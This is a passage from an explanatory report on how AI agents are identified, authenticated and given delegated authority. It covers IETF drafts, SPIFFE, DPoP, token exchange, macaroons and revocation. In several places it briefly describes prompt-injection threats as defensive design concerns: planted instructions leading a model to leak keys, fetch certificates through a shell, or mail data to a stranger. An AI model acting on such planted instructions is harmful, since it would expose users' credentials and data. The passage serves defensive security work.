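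One identifier for the software and another for the instance may not be enough. In McGuinness's draft, an instance is a specific session, task or running program. Carleton's identifier names a hosted agent with its own context and configuration, which might outlast many sessions. If Alice's company keeps one agent in a chat channel for six months, its client identifier is too general to single it out, and an identifier for one session can't track it for the whole period. Neither identifies the configured agent, which may be what the company's staff mean by "the agent".

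Support for Carleton's approach has grown. The first version of the draft, in August 2026, had one author, from Anthropic. By November, Campbell of Ping Identity and three others from OpenAI, Okta and Defakto Security had joined as authors. The draft is still exploratory and has no formal standing at the IETF, and its authors stress that it does not represent their employers' plans.

### Agent IDs, cards and registries

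An identifier is of little use to a stranger unless it leads to information about the agent. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to give an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session with Claude 3. Anyone dealing with that instance could then see information that would help them decide whether and how to engage with it. They suggested an implementation for *deployers*, the companies that put AI systems into service. They thought IDs were most worthwhile for systems that could have a large impact on the world, for example by making payments or contacting real people.

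According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, an agent dealing with strangers needs a global identifier, one that works anywhere on the internet. Linking it to a local identifier would let the agent's home organization confirm that the agent exists. The paper does not assume that one central authority must know every agent.

*Agent cards* are a simpler method, which Google introduced with its Agent2Agent protocol for communication between agents. An agent card is a file at a standard web address that lists the agent's name, contact address and skills, and the kind of authentication it requires. The publisher may sign the card, and the signature shows which key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. But a dishonest operator could sign a false card because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the contents are the publisher's own claims and no third party checks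 them.

The two IETF proposals are more specific about who vouches for an agent. McGuinness's record must contain an instance identifier and may add the platform, the model and evidence about the machine. An *attester* signs it, and the draft distinguishes three levels of assurance:

- **The platform itself:** the record is only as reliable as the platform's internal bookkeeping.
- **Hardware:** the attester includes evidence from a protected part of the machine, which supports claims about where the agent is running.
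- **An independent party:** for instance, a company vouches for agents that it runs on another firm's platform.

The draft forbids presenting the first level as either of the others. This matters because the platform will usually be the attester and may have reasons to make its agents look trustworthy.

In Carleton's design, the hosting platform always vouches for the agent. The customer's administrator sets up this trust once, by adding the platform to the list of platforms that the receiving service's authorization server accepts for that customer. The server then accepts the platform's agents, including ones that are new to it. Each agent has an identifier that the platform may never change or reassign. The agent's record can also contain a readable name, groups, roles and the channel in which the agent works. In Carleton's example, an agent called "Support Triage Agent" belongs to a support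 engineering group and has the role of responder. The receiving service decides which permissions those properties grant.

This arrangement works well for agents that appear and disappear quickly, but it has no signal that an agent has retired for good. The platform stops signing for the agent, so the receiving service cannot tell whether the agent has retired or is temporarily inactive.

Registries can record who owns an agent and whether it has been retired. Otsuka and colleagues report that the Non-Human Identity Management Group, an industry body, wants an authoritative registry with a named owner for every identity. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency advises organizations to keep a registry of trusted agents. China already has an official filing system, but it registers public-facing AI services, and a single service may run a huge number of agents or none.

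A registry is useful only if it is kept up to date, and updating a central list for each short-lived sub-agent would be as impractical as registering each one as an OAuth client. It makes more sense for a company to register its long-lived agents and their owners, and let the platform issue identifiers for individual instances. Carleton's draft would allow this, since a platform may list its agents in a customer's identity system but doesn't have to before they can work.

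ORCID, the main identifier system for researchers, is only for humans, and *AICID* (2026) proposes separate identifiers for AI scientists. The paper describes Project Rachel, an experiment in which an automated AI identity published papers and received citations and a journal editor's invitation to review someone else's work. Readers following such an author would want its identifier to stay the same when its model changed, but anyone repeating its research would need to know which model produced each paper. One identifier could serve both groups only if every paper also recorded the model.

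In August 2026, US intelligence agencies were considering identity records for AI agents. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reports a speech by Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, and describes the emerging requirement as a digital "birth certificate" for people, devices and AI agents. The phrase appears to be the reporter's. The article quotes Cossa calling for "a common identity system", which would then determine what each agent may do. His office planned to begin testing an identity service that autumn. The article does not specify what a birth certificate would contain or which agency would issue it.

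A person's birth certificate records facts that do not change, such as the date and place of birth and the parents' names. A similar record for an agent could state who created it, when, and on which platform, all of which would be useful to an investigator. It could also list the agent's original model and instructions, but the agent might be using different ones within a week.

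## How an agent proves its identity

Any program can claim to be Alice's assistant, so a birth certificate for the assistant helps the record server only if the server can tell that the program connecting to it is the assistant. The usual proof is still a secret string, which works badly for agents.

### What a secret string proves

A password, an API key and a bearer token all prove that the caller has a copy of a particular string. If only one program has ever had the string, a server can infer which program is calling. But NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens in markdown files and logs. Agents routinely read such files, so a key in a project's notes can enter a model's context and then end up in a chat transcript or a request to an outside tool.

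Companies also share keys among agents for administrative reasons. Carleton observes that the person who creates an agent typically has no authority to create credentials at the services the agent will use. Getting a separate key for every agent would require an administrator each time, so in practice all the agents in an installation use one credential, which doesn't identify the agent that is calling. If the key leaks, the company cannot replace it without updating every program that uses it.

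A bearer token can have narrower limits than an API key, and it may contain the assistant's name. But that name identifies the client that obtained the token, which may not be the program presenting it. Long-lived tokens make this problem worse, because an assistant that runs for ten minutes may leave behind a token that works for months.

### An identity without a starting secret

A company could give each agent its own secret and replace it every hour, but then the agent would need another secret to collect each new one. Engineers sometimes call this other secret "credential zero" (Vega, 2020, *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*). SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open standards that removes the need for it. The infrastructure that runs a program confirms the program's identity, so the program needs no secret to begin with.

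A SPIFFE ID consists of a *trust domain*, such as an organization or department, and a path within it. In Vega's example, a payments program has the path "billing/payments" in the trust domain "acme.com". An administrator first writes a *registration entry* listing the conditions a program must meet to receive the ID. The payments program must run on an Amazon machine in a particular security group, in the part of the company's container system set aside for payments, under a particular service account, and from a specific container image.

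SPIRE is software that implements the SPIFFE standards. It has a central server, which signs identities, and a helper program on every machine. (The documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows the process on a machine in Amazon's cloud:

1. **Checking the machine.** The helper obtains an identity document for the machine from Amazon and sends it to the SPIRE server, which confirms it with Amazon. Outside a cloud, a key in a security chip or a single-use token from an administrator can serve instead.
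2. **Sending the entries.** The server gives the helper a certificate of its own and the registration entries that apply to that machine.
3. **Preparing certificates.** The helper creates a pair of keys for each entry, one private and one public. The server signs a certificate that links the public key to the SPIFFE ID. The private key never crosses the network.
4. **Identifying the process.** A program on the machine asks the helper for its identity, without presenting a password. The helper learns from the operating system which process is asking, and then looks up details such as its user account, file path or container.
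5. **Matching it to an entry.** The helper compares those details with the registration entries and gives the program the certificate and private key for the entry that matches.

The checks on the machine and the process are a form of *attestation*, and they result in a signed certificate that other systems can verify. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires. Someone who steals the private key can impersonate the program until the certificate expires. A company can retire an agent by no longer renewing its certificate, although the last one will remain valid for the rest of its hour.

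SPIRE concentrates trust in a few components. An attacker who controls the server's database can register their own programs or add their own keys to the list that every other program trusts. Vega also considers attackers who break out of the isolation between programs on one machine, which could let them steal another program's identity.

The strength of the evidence depends on the registration entry too. If an entry specifies only a user account, every program under that account matches it. NIST notes that many developers like to run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, where such an entry could not distinguish the agent from the developer's other programs. Copies of an agent that match the same entry also receive the same SPIFFE ID, and copies on one machine can receive the same certificate, because the helper hands out the one it has already prepared. A company that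 needs to trace an incident to one copy therefore has to write a separate entry for each copy or add an instance identifier such as McGuinness's.

### Both sides present a certificate

TLS is the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. Usually only the website presents a certificate, and the visitor proves their identity later, for instance with a password. In *mutual TLS*, both sides present certificates while setting up the connection.

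When the assistant connects to the record server, each side checks that the other's certificate has not expired and that a trusted authority signed it. Each also signs part of the exchange with its private key, so a copied certificate is useless without the key. A recording of an earlier connection is useless too, because the signatures cover values the two sides have just generated. Once the connection is open, nobody on the network between them can read or alter what they send.

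This works only if the connection runs directly from the assistant to the record server. Many companies put a *load balancer* in between, which ends the encrypted connection, reads the request and opens a new connection to one of several servers. The record server then receives the load balancer's certificate instead of the assistant's. SPIFFE has a signed bearer token for such cases. Anyone who intercepts the token can use it, so Vega recommends certificates wherever possible.

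### Tying a token to a key

Mutual TLS can establish that the assistant is calling. The assistant still needs an OAuth access token to show what it may do, and if that is a bearer token, a thief can use it from elsewhere. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify a way to make the token useless without a private key. For Alice's assistant, it would work as follows:

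1. The harness creates a pair of keys. When it asks the authorization server for a token, it attaches a *proof*, a short message that contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
2. The authorization server checks the proof and issues a token bound to that public key, for example by putting a fingerprint of the key in the token.
3. For every request to the record server, the harness signs a new proof. It contains a unique identifier, the time, the server address, the method (whether the request reads or writes, for instance) and a hash of the token.
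4. The record server checks the signature, compares the proof with the request, and confirms that the token is bound to the same key. If anything does not match, it refuses the request.

If the record server accidentally writes the assistant's token to a log and an employee copies it, the employee cannot sign a new proof. If the log also contains an old proof, that proof works only for the same method and address and only for a short time, and the server can reject any proof whose identifier it has seen before. The address also stops a dishonest service from taking a token it has received and presenting it elsewhere.

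A DPoP proof shows that the caller has the key to which the token is bound. It does not cover the contents of the request, which rely on TLS for protection. It also does not authenticate the client, since any program can create a key pair, so the authorization server needs other evidence that the key belongs to the assistant. The assistant's SPIFFE certificate can provide that evidence when the harness requests the token.

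DPoP also doesn't help if an attacker can run code inside the client. Fett and colleagues explain that malicious code inserted into a web page can have the browser sign proofs with the private key, even if the code cannot copy the key. The code can also prepare proofs with future timestamps and send them elsewhere for later use. A server can block these prepared proofs by requiring each one to include an unpredictable value that the server has recently issued. Fett and colleagues see no likely defense against code that signs proofs and uses them immediately, except keeping the code out of the page.

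### The IETF's framework for agents

These methods all existed before companies began to deploy agents. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo recalls an IETF meeting in Montreal where each working group approached agents from its own angle, while new proposals reinvented token formats and even the idea of workload identity. Lombardo and Pieter Kasselman concluded that the field had enough standards but had not put them together, a problem they called the "assembly gap".

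The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a workload. It describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a set of functions that one or more products could provide. It defines no new protocol, and instead matches most of these functions to standards that already exist or are in preparation. Many of those standards come from the IETF working group on workload identity, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments).

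| Layer | Function | What the draft proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Gives each agent one stable name | A WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID |
| Credentials | Tie the name to a key | Short-lived certificates or signed tokens |
| Provisioning | Issues and renews credentials while the agent runs | SPIFFE or a similar system |
| Authentication | Proves control of the key to other systems | Mutual TLS, proof tokens or signed requests |
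| Authorization | Obtains and checks permission | OAuth, alongside a company's other access rules |
| Monitoring and remediation | Records activity and reduces access when risk changes | Audit logs and the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework |
| Policy | Sets the rules for the other layers | Left to each organization |
| Compliance | Compares what happened with the rules | Left to each organization |

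The proof tokens and signed requests are for connections that pass through a load balancer or another intermediary. A WIMSE proof token works much like a DPoP proof, except that it goes with a workload's identity token. A signed request can protect more, because the signature also covers a hash of the contents. (Websites can use signed requests to recognize agents from outside, too.)

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. Because some older services may not accept certificates, their draft allows an agent to start from a short-lived identity and exchange its main credential for one that a particular service accepts.

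Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already let customers' programs connect with workload identities instead of static keys. This is good evidence that the approach is practical for a customer's programs calling a large provider, but weaker evidence for the whole framework, which also has to cover smaller services and tasks that cross several organizations.

In June, according to the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer, who works on another WIMSE draft, wanted the group to adopt the draft but found that it read like a "shopping list of standards". Sheffer could not tell whether WIMSE's methods were enough or some tasks also required OAuth. At the IETF's July meeting in Vienna, most of those who spoke supported the draft. One participant opposed adopting it so soon because it mixed up definitions. Another doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether a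 program with only a client identifier and a secret would count as one.

By September the WIMSE group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group will use the text as a starting point, but it does not make AIMS a standard.

### What AIMS leaves unfinished

The July version, the last before the name changed, requires each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier but does not define what counts as one agent. It also puts the agent's identity in the token's client identifier, which McGuinness would reserve for the software that all instances share. The WIMSE group will have to reconcile the two approaches or choose between them.

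The draft also doesn't specify what evidence a company must collect before it issues a credential. It discusses security chips, software measurements and statements by the operator, but requires none of them. A company could comply by checking the hardware and the exact software, or by accepting an administrator's word. A relying party outside the company therefore learns little from the fact that an agent uses AIMS, and also has to find out how the issuer checks its agents.

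The draft explicitly excludes how to turn a task into a list of permissions. When Alice asks in ordinary language for a report, something has to work out that the task requires certain records and a message to one recipient. Kasselman and colleagues say this should happen in a planning stage before the agent requests access, but they do not specify how. This may be the hardest part of authorization for an agent.

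How a user should approve an action in the middle of a task is also unresolved. The draft requires a grant from the authorization server and does not let an agent treat a click on "allow" in its own window as authorization. In the existing protocol for asking a user on another device, the client starts the exchange, but an agent may discover halfway through a task that the service requires confirmation. Lombardo describes a newer proposal in which the service issues a signed challenge and the agent passes it on so that the authorization server can ask the user.

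Several standards that AIMS depends on were still incomplete in July. The WIMSE credentials draft still had comments to resolve, and the proof token had progressed little since the previous meeting, although the teams working on both hoped to finish by November. The architecture document no longer matched the credentials draft.

In Vienna, Karthik Rampalli presented a proposal for cases in which sub-agents use the credentials of the agent that started them, so that every request seems to come from that first agent. A participant asked how this could happen if the credential required proof of possession. The minutes record no answer, but a likely one is that proof of possession only stops a credential from being used without its key. A harness that runs both agents can use the key for either, so its signature does not show which agent initiated the request.

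### Keeping keys away from the model

Under AIMS, the model itself must not have access to the agent's credentials or to any that its tools need, so that prompt injection cannot make it disclose them.

Keeping keys out of the model's context also makes sense for ordinary reasons. The context may go to another company that runs the model, and the harness may save it in a transcript, condense it or pass part of it to a sub-agent. Any key in the context can be copied to those places too. The model does not need the key, because the harness can add it to the finished tool call.

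The harness does not need to hold the key either. A separate *broker* can receive the harness's requests and connect to other systems for it. Vega describes this arrangement for ordinary workloads, where a proxy called Envoy uses the SPIFFE certificate to make the mutual TLS connections. A broker is smaller than a harness and does not have to load outside tools, so attackers have fewer ways to break in. For services that accept only passwords or API keys, the broker can use its SPIFFE certificate to log in to a secure store, fetch the password or API key and attach it to the request, so that neither the model nor the harness receives it.

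An agent with a shell needs a further precaution, because SPIRE gives an identity to any process that matches a registration entry. If the harness runs the model's shell commands inside its own container, and the entry describes only that container, a command could fetch the assistant's certificate and private key from SPIRE's helper and print both into the model's context. The company can prevent this by running shell commands in a separate sandbox that matches no entry and cannot reach the helper or the broker.

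Users can defeat these measures by typing a password into the conversation. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called *elicitation* for requesting more information from the user during a task, and NIST points out that someone could use it to ask for credentials. Its specification includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way, but that will not stop a malicious tool.

Hiding the key keeps it from leaking, but the model can still cause the harness to use it, just as malicious code in Fett and colleagues' web page could obtain signatures without copying the key. If a sentence in a document leads the model to request a record, the broker will sign that request like any other.

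### The assistant's first request

Suppose Alice's company follows all of this advice. It runs her assistant in a container on a cloud machine, next to a broker that holds the assistant's SPIFFE certificate and a key-bound access token. Alice asks for her report. The model reads her message and the list of tools, and produces a call to read record 17. The harness passes the call to the broker, which opens a mutual TLS connection to the record server and sends the request with the token and a new DPoP proof.

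The record server checks the certificate, the token and the proof, and all three are valid. Before it releases the record, it can establish some facts about the request but not others:

| Question | Has the record server verified it? |
|---|---|
| Does the caller control the right private keys? | Yes, from the TLS exchange and the DPoP proof |
| Did a process meet the conditions registered for the assistant? | Yes, if SPIRE, the machine and the cloud provider are reliable |
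| Does that process still meet them? | Not directly, because the certificate may be up to an hour old |
| Which copy of the assistant is calling? | Only if each copy has its own identifier |
| Does the token allow the assistant to read this record? | Yes, if the token's limits are that specific |
| Is the assistant working for Alice? | Not from the certificate, although a delegation token could show it |
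| Which model chose the record? | No |
| Why did the model choose it? | No |

The last two answers would not change if SPIRE examined the container more carefully. The container holds the harness, but the model often runs on another company's machines and returns text over the network.

The company can't tell from the request why the agent made it, because the method, address, token and proof it contains would be the same even if the model had misread Alice's message or followed a planted instruction. The company could require agents to state a reason with each request, but the model would also write that reason, so it could be wrong too.

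## Acting for someone else: delegated authority

An agent's certificate identifies the agent but not the person it is working for. Alice's assistant could use her authority by *impersonating* her, which means presenting a token that identifies only Alice. Or she could *delegate* to the assistant, so that it acts under its own name with authority she has granted. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specifies tokens for both. If the assistant opens record 17 at 10:02, the record server's log will contain one of these entries:

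| Method | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Impersonation | 10:02, alice, read record 17 |
| Delegation | 10:02, assistant-7 for alice, read record 17 |

Impersonation does not necessarily give the assistant all of Alice's permissions, since the token might allow only a single read in the next minute. But the server cannot apply a rule to agents alone, such as blocking them from salary records that Alice is allowed to read.

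South recommends replacing impersonation with delegation. This is hardest for agents that click and type on websites. If the assistant uses a browser in which Alice is already logged in, its requests use her session, and the website can hardly distinguish them from hers.

### "Speaks for"

Computer scientists had a precise account of delegation long before OAuth. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, treat every request as a statement that some principal "says". Their basic relation is "speaks for", written A ⇒ B:

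*If A ⇒ B, and A says s, then B says s.*

A person can reach a computer only through a channel, such as a terminal or an encrypted connection, so the computer always has to work out whose requests a channel carries. Alice's keyboard speaks for Alice, meaning that the computer treats requests from it as hers. If her assistant also spoke for her without qualification, it would be impersonating her with all of her authority.

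Lampson and colleagues mention a narrower version, in which A speaks for B only about reading files, or only about one file. For delegation they define a compound principal, "B for A", which here would be "assistant for Alice". Setting it up takes two statements:

1. Alice declares that the assistant, when it quotes her, speaks for "assistant for Alice".
2. The assistant accepts by making the same declaration, quoting Alice.

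Alice and the assistant both have to consent because a request from "assistant for Alice" is supposed to come from both of them. The assistant also has to quote Alice explicitly, so that it does not accidentally use her authority when it makes a request for a colleague.

An administrator can then give "assistant for Alice" fewer permissions than Alice. In the system that Lampson and colleagues built, an access rule could allow only the accounting program, running on a particular machine for a particular user, to read a file.

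They also point out that a principal quoting another "could be mistaken or lying". An assistant that misreads Alice's message is mistaken in this sense, but its request is still valid under their rules because Alice agreed in advance to let it quote her.

### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth *token exchange* puts much of this into practice. To get a token for the record server, the assistant's harness would do the following:

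1. It sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which represents Alice, and an *actor token*, which represents the assistant. It also names the service it wants to call and the access it needs.
2. The authorization server checks both tokens against its policies. Alice's token may contain an entry listing who is allowed to act for her.
3. If everything is in order, the server issues a new token that names both Alice and the assistant.

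The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-7" },
  "scope": "records.read",
  "aud": "https://records.example.com",
  "exp": 1796465700
}
```

The subject ("sub") is Alice, and the actor ("act") is the assistant. The scope allows reading records, and the audience ("aud") is the only service that should accept the token. The token expires at 10:15 on December 5, 2026, which "exp" gives in seconds since the start of 1970. A real token would also name its issuer and carry the issuer's signature.

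Token exchange does not guarantee delegation. If the harness sends only Alice's token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if it also sends the assistant's token, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token names the assistant. The server should authenticate whoever asks for the exchange. Otherwise, as Jones warns, someone who steals one token can trade it for others.

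A harness can also get more access than it needs by combining its requests. If it requests a single token for reading and sending at the record server and the mail server, the request covers both actions at both servers. Requesting a separate token for each server would be safer.

Now suppose the assistant has the reviewing agent check the report's figures. The reviewing agent needs its own token for the record server, and a second exchange can nest one actor inside another:

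```
"sub": "alice",
"act": { "sub": "reviewer-3",
         "act": { "sub": "assistant-7" } }
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. Earlier actors are "informational only" under the standard, so the record server may base its decision only on the reviewing agent and the token's main fields, such as the subject and scope.

One good reason for this rule is that the reviewing agent should not gain permissions from its history. If the record server allows assistant-7 to open record 17, the reviewing agent should not get the same access just because assistant-7 appears in its token. The record server also has no direct evidence that the assistant took part, only the authorization server's assertion. The drawback is that even if security staff have just suspended the assistant, the record server is not supposed to refuse the reviewing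 agent on the basis of that history.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a version of OAuth delegation for agents. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a *delegation token* links the two and limits what the agent may do. A service can check all three. The paper also suggests that people describe these limits in ordinary language, which software would turn into formal access rules. Ibrahim and Li draw on the paper to argue that limiting an agent's resources is more practical than listing its actions, since an agent may take actions that nobody thought to list.

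### Narrowing authority at each hop

Every time one principal passes authority to another, the chain of delegation gains a *hop*. The rule of *attenuation* is that authority may become narrower at each hop but never wider. If P₀ is the set of everything Alice may do, P₁ the set of everything the assistant may do for her, and P₂ the set for the reviewing agent, then

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

and in general the permissions at each hop must be a subset of those at the hop before. For Alice's report, the sets might be:

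| Set | Principal | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | Alice | Read, edit and delete records 1–5,000; send mail to anyone |
| P₁ | Assistant | Read records 1–40; send one message to the chosen recipient |
| P₂ | Reviewing agent | Read records 12–17 |

Alice may edit record 12, but the assistant may not, so it cannot give the reviewing agent permission to edit it. The reviewing agent also has no permission to send mail, so an instruction planted in record 14 cannot make it mail the draft to a stranger unless it has other credentials.

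These subsets describe Alice's permissions at the moment of delegation, but those permissions may change. She might lose access to record 15 at noon while the reviewing agent still has a token for it. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) proposes that services allow an action only if the agent's delegated authority and the user's current permissions both cover it. If a service checks only the agent's authority, the agent could become a confused deputy and open somebody else's records. Giving the agent all of its user's permissions avoids that mistake, but anyone who compromises the agent then gains all of the user's access.

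Attenuation also needs credentials that can express the limits. Alice has approved one summary for one recipient, but Zhou and Zhang show how her company's systems could reduce this to a general permission to send mail. The mail server would then check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to the wrong person. Either the credential has to include the limits, or something has to enforce them before the request reaches the mail server.

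The subset rule also does not limit totals. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates that permission to two purchasing agents. Neither has more authority than the first agent had, but together they can buy two items. The solution is a shared record in which an agent reserves a purchase before making it. The system has to check the record and reserve the purchase in a single step, so that two agents cannot both reserve the last item.

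### Restrictions that nobody can remove

With token exchange, an authorization server narrows the permissions at each hop. A *macaroon* is a token whose permissions its holder can narrow without contacting any server (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, *Macaroons*, 2014). It relies on a *keyed hash*, a fingerprint of a message that only someone with a particular secret key can compute.

Suppose the record server has a secret key K and issues a macaroon to the assistant. The macaroon contains an identifier, two restrictions and a final signature. The server computes that signature in three steps, each time using the previous result as the key:

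- S₀ = hash(K, identifier)
- S₁ = hash(S₀, "records 1–40")
- S₂ = hash(S₁, "read only")

The assistant receives only S₂. To delegate to the reviewing agent, it adds another restriction and computes a new signature:

- S₃ = hash(S₂, "records 12–17")

It then passes on the identifier, the three restrictions and S₃, but not S₂. The reviewing agent cannot delete "records 12–17", because the remaining restrictions would need S₂ as their signature, and it cannot compute S₂ from S₃. It cannot change "12–17" to "12–40" either, because it would need S₂ to compute the new signature. It can still add restrictions and pass a narrower macaroon to someone else.

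When a request arrives, the record server recomputes the whole chain from K and compares the result with the signature in the macaroon. It then checks the request against every restriction. Adding "records 1–5,000" would have no effect, because the earlier restrictions still apply. If C is the set of requests that a new restriction allows, the new permissions are P₂ = P₁ ∩ C, which is always a subset of P₁.

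Restrictions can also depend on circumstances, such as the time or the caller's network address. A macaroon can require fresh proof from another service, for example that a certain user is logged in or that nobody has revoked the permission. This partly answers Ibrahim and Li's objection that a token's contents cannot adapt once a server has issued it. They propose attaching conditions to each delegation, such as working only inside the company's network, and having the system check them at every request. Macaroons can do the same for any condition the service can observe.

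Macaroons have two main disadvantages. They are bearer tokens, so a thief can use one within its limits unless a restriction ties it to a particular device or key. Also, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because nobody else has K. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key variant that others could verify.

Another difficulty for agents is that a basic macaroon lists restrictions but not the principals who added them. It would stop the reviewing agent from opening record 18, but it would not show that the assistant had delegated to that agent. Nested actor claims list the agents in order but do not prove that each had less authority than the one before. A company that wants both the restrictions and the list of agents has to combine the two methods or rely on its authorization server to enforce the limits.

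South presents token exchange and macaroons as suited to different settings. With token exchange, an agent goes back to an authorization server at each hop, which keeps policy in one place and makes revocation simpler but takes time. With macaroons, an agent narrows its token locally, which suits decentralized groups of agents that start and finish quickly but makes revocation harder. Token exchange seems the better default inside one company, where the authorization server is close by and everyone already relies on it.

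### Delegation between organizations

Suppose the assistant needs charts for the report, and Alice's company has an account with an outside charting service. The charting service has its own authorization server, which does not accept the company's tokens. Kasselman and colleagues recommend identity and authorization chaining. The assistant asks the company's authorization server for a signed *grant* addressed to the charting service, then presents it to the charting service's server, which issues a token under its own rules.

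An *identity assertion grant* is a version of this for organizations that trust the same identity provider. Alice has already logged in through her company's provider, which the charting service also uses for its business customers. The assistant exchanges evidence of her login for a grant, so she does not have to log in and approve access again. This suits companies that arrange employees' access to many online services.

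A related problem arises inside the charting service, where one request may pass through a dozen small programs. If each passes along the assistant's access token, an attacker who finds the token in a log could use it to make a different request. The service can instead exchange the access token for a *transaction token*, which is short-lived, tied to that one transaction and its details, and unusable as an access token. Kasselman and colleagues also warn tool developers against forwarding an agent's token to the services behind the tool, and recommend obtaining a new one for each service.

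| Mechanism | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Obtain a narrower token or record an actor | Published IETF standard since 2020 |
| Identity and authorization chaining | Carry authority to another organization's authorization server | Draft adopted by the OAuth working group |
| Identity assertion grant | Do the same using an existing login | Draft adopted by the OAuth working group in 2025 |
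| Transaction token | Limit authority to one transaction inside a service | Draft adopted by the OAuth working group |
| Reece's ten requirements | Describe what delegation between strangers would need | One author's draft from August 2026, without a proposed mechanism |

The adopted drafts help organizations that already have some relationship. Reece considers organizations that have none, and concludes that no widely deployed mechanism is sufficient for them. The receiving service would have to verify the whole chain of delegation, including that no agent exceeded the authority of the agent before it or changed the name of the person at the start of the chain.

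Reece also wants the service to be able to do this without contacting the first organization at every request. Such calls take time, fail whenever the first organization's server is down, and reveal to that organization where and when its agents are working.

A service can automatically download the public key of a company it has never dealt with, but the key alone does not prove that the company is who it claims to be. Someone has to link the key to the company once, and later keys can rely on that link. Reece therefore suggests demanding stronger evidence for actions with more serious consequences.

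### Stopping an agent that is already running

At 10:05, Alice changes her mind about the report while the reviewing agent is still reading records. Her company cancels the assistant's token, but the reviewing agent has its own token from the exchange. Under Jones's standard, an exchange does not tightly link the new token to the old one, so canceling the assistant's token doesn't necessarily affect the reviewing agent's. Some systems pass revocations along, but the standard doesn't require it.

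If the assistant had used a macaroon instead, the company might not know that the reviewing agent had a copy. The record server could reject the macaroon's identifier, but that would disable every copy derived from it, including any that other agents still legitimately needed. South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved".

The simplest protection is to make delegations expire quickly. Lampson and colleagues let them expire after about 30 minutes unless the user's workstation renewed them. When the user logged out, the workstation deleted the key it needed for renewal. This fails for jobs that have to continue after the user has left. For those, they suggested a highly available "agent for the user" that would renew the credentials until the user told it to stop, but they had not worked out the details. An AI agent that works overnight would also need its delegation renewed after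 the user logs out.

A fast agent can also do a great deal in a short time. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest estimating the number of operations that outdated permissions might allow as

v × (T + d)

where v is the number of operations per second, T is how long systems keep relying on stored permissions, and d is how long news of a revocation takes to arrive. An agent that makes one request per second, with a lifetime of five minutes and a delay of ten seconds, could make 310 requests. South therefore suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the time. A token good for 20 reads allows at most 20, however fast the agent works.

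The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework also lets one system tell others that it has ended a session or that an agent has become riskier. Kasselman and colleagues require recipients to stop using affected tokens and stored decisions. This helps only if every relevant service receives the messages and acts on them. If the agent itself is compromised, the company should also delete its registration, because the agent may otherwise be able to get a new token.

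As Zhou and Zhang explain, an immediate revocation can block the reviewing agent's next read, but the agent still has whatever it has read so far. If the assistant has already submitted a message to the mail server, only the mail server can cancel it.

### Agents that work for two people

Suppose the reviewing agent also works for Alice's colleague Bob, has authority through both of their assistants, and has started a sub-agent to check some calculations. If Alice's assistant withdraws its delegation, a system that treats delegation as a simple tree will stop the reviewing agent and its sub-agent, and Bob's work will stop too.

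Liu and colleagues define more exactly whom a revocation should affect. They draw the principals as points in a graph and each delegation as an arrow. Some points are *roots*, whose authority everyone accepts. An agent is authorized as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root. If G is the graph and e is the withdrawn delegation, then the agents that should lose their authority are

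reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

or, in words, the agents that a root could reach before the withdrawal but cannot reach after it. With Bob's path intact, neither the reviewing agent nor its sub-agent belongs to this set. If Bob's assistant had never delegated to the reviewing agent, both would.

If Alice and Bob withdraw at the same time, a system that checks each withdrawal separately will find that neither affects any agent, because the other path still exists. The reviewing agent then keeps running without anyone's authority. The system has to remove both arrows before it looks for surviving paths. In random graphs, separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

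Revocation can also reach too few agents when a delegation chain crosses between organizations, because a system that revokes only the agents it manages will miss a sub-agent at another company. VERA addresses this with signed records of each delegation and revocation, which let the other company work out for itself which agents have lost their authority.

Liu and colleagues tested VERA in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, by running 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In all 320 withdrawals where an agent had another source of authority, VERA's rule left the agent running and the tree method stopped it. Revocation within one organization missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects crossed an organizational boundary. A service checks the proof when it receives a revocation, not at every tool call, and the check took just under half a second for a graph of 2,000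 agents.

These scores mostly follow from the definitions, because a tree method always ignores a second source of authority. It would be more useful to know how often real agents have two sources, but there is little evidence on this. In 13 of the 25 combinations, an agent had more than one source, but these were controlled workloads. The paper also examined 47 workflow graphs from public LangGraph applications. In 31 of them, some steps had several predecessors, but the graphs show the order in which steps run, not who granted authority to whom.

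VERA's rule also needs to be applied carefully in Alice's case, because the reviewing agent should keep working for Bob but should not use his authority to finish Alice's review. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not cover authority tied to a particular path, or tasks that need approval from several people at once. VERA determines which agents to stop, but they leave open how revocations reach other organizations quickly.

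### Weaknesses of longer chains

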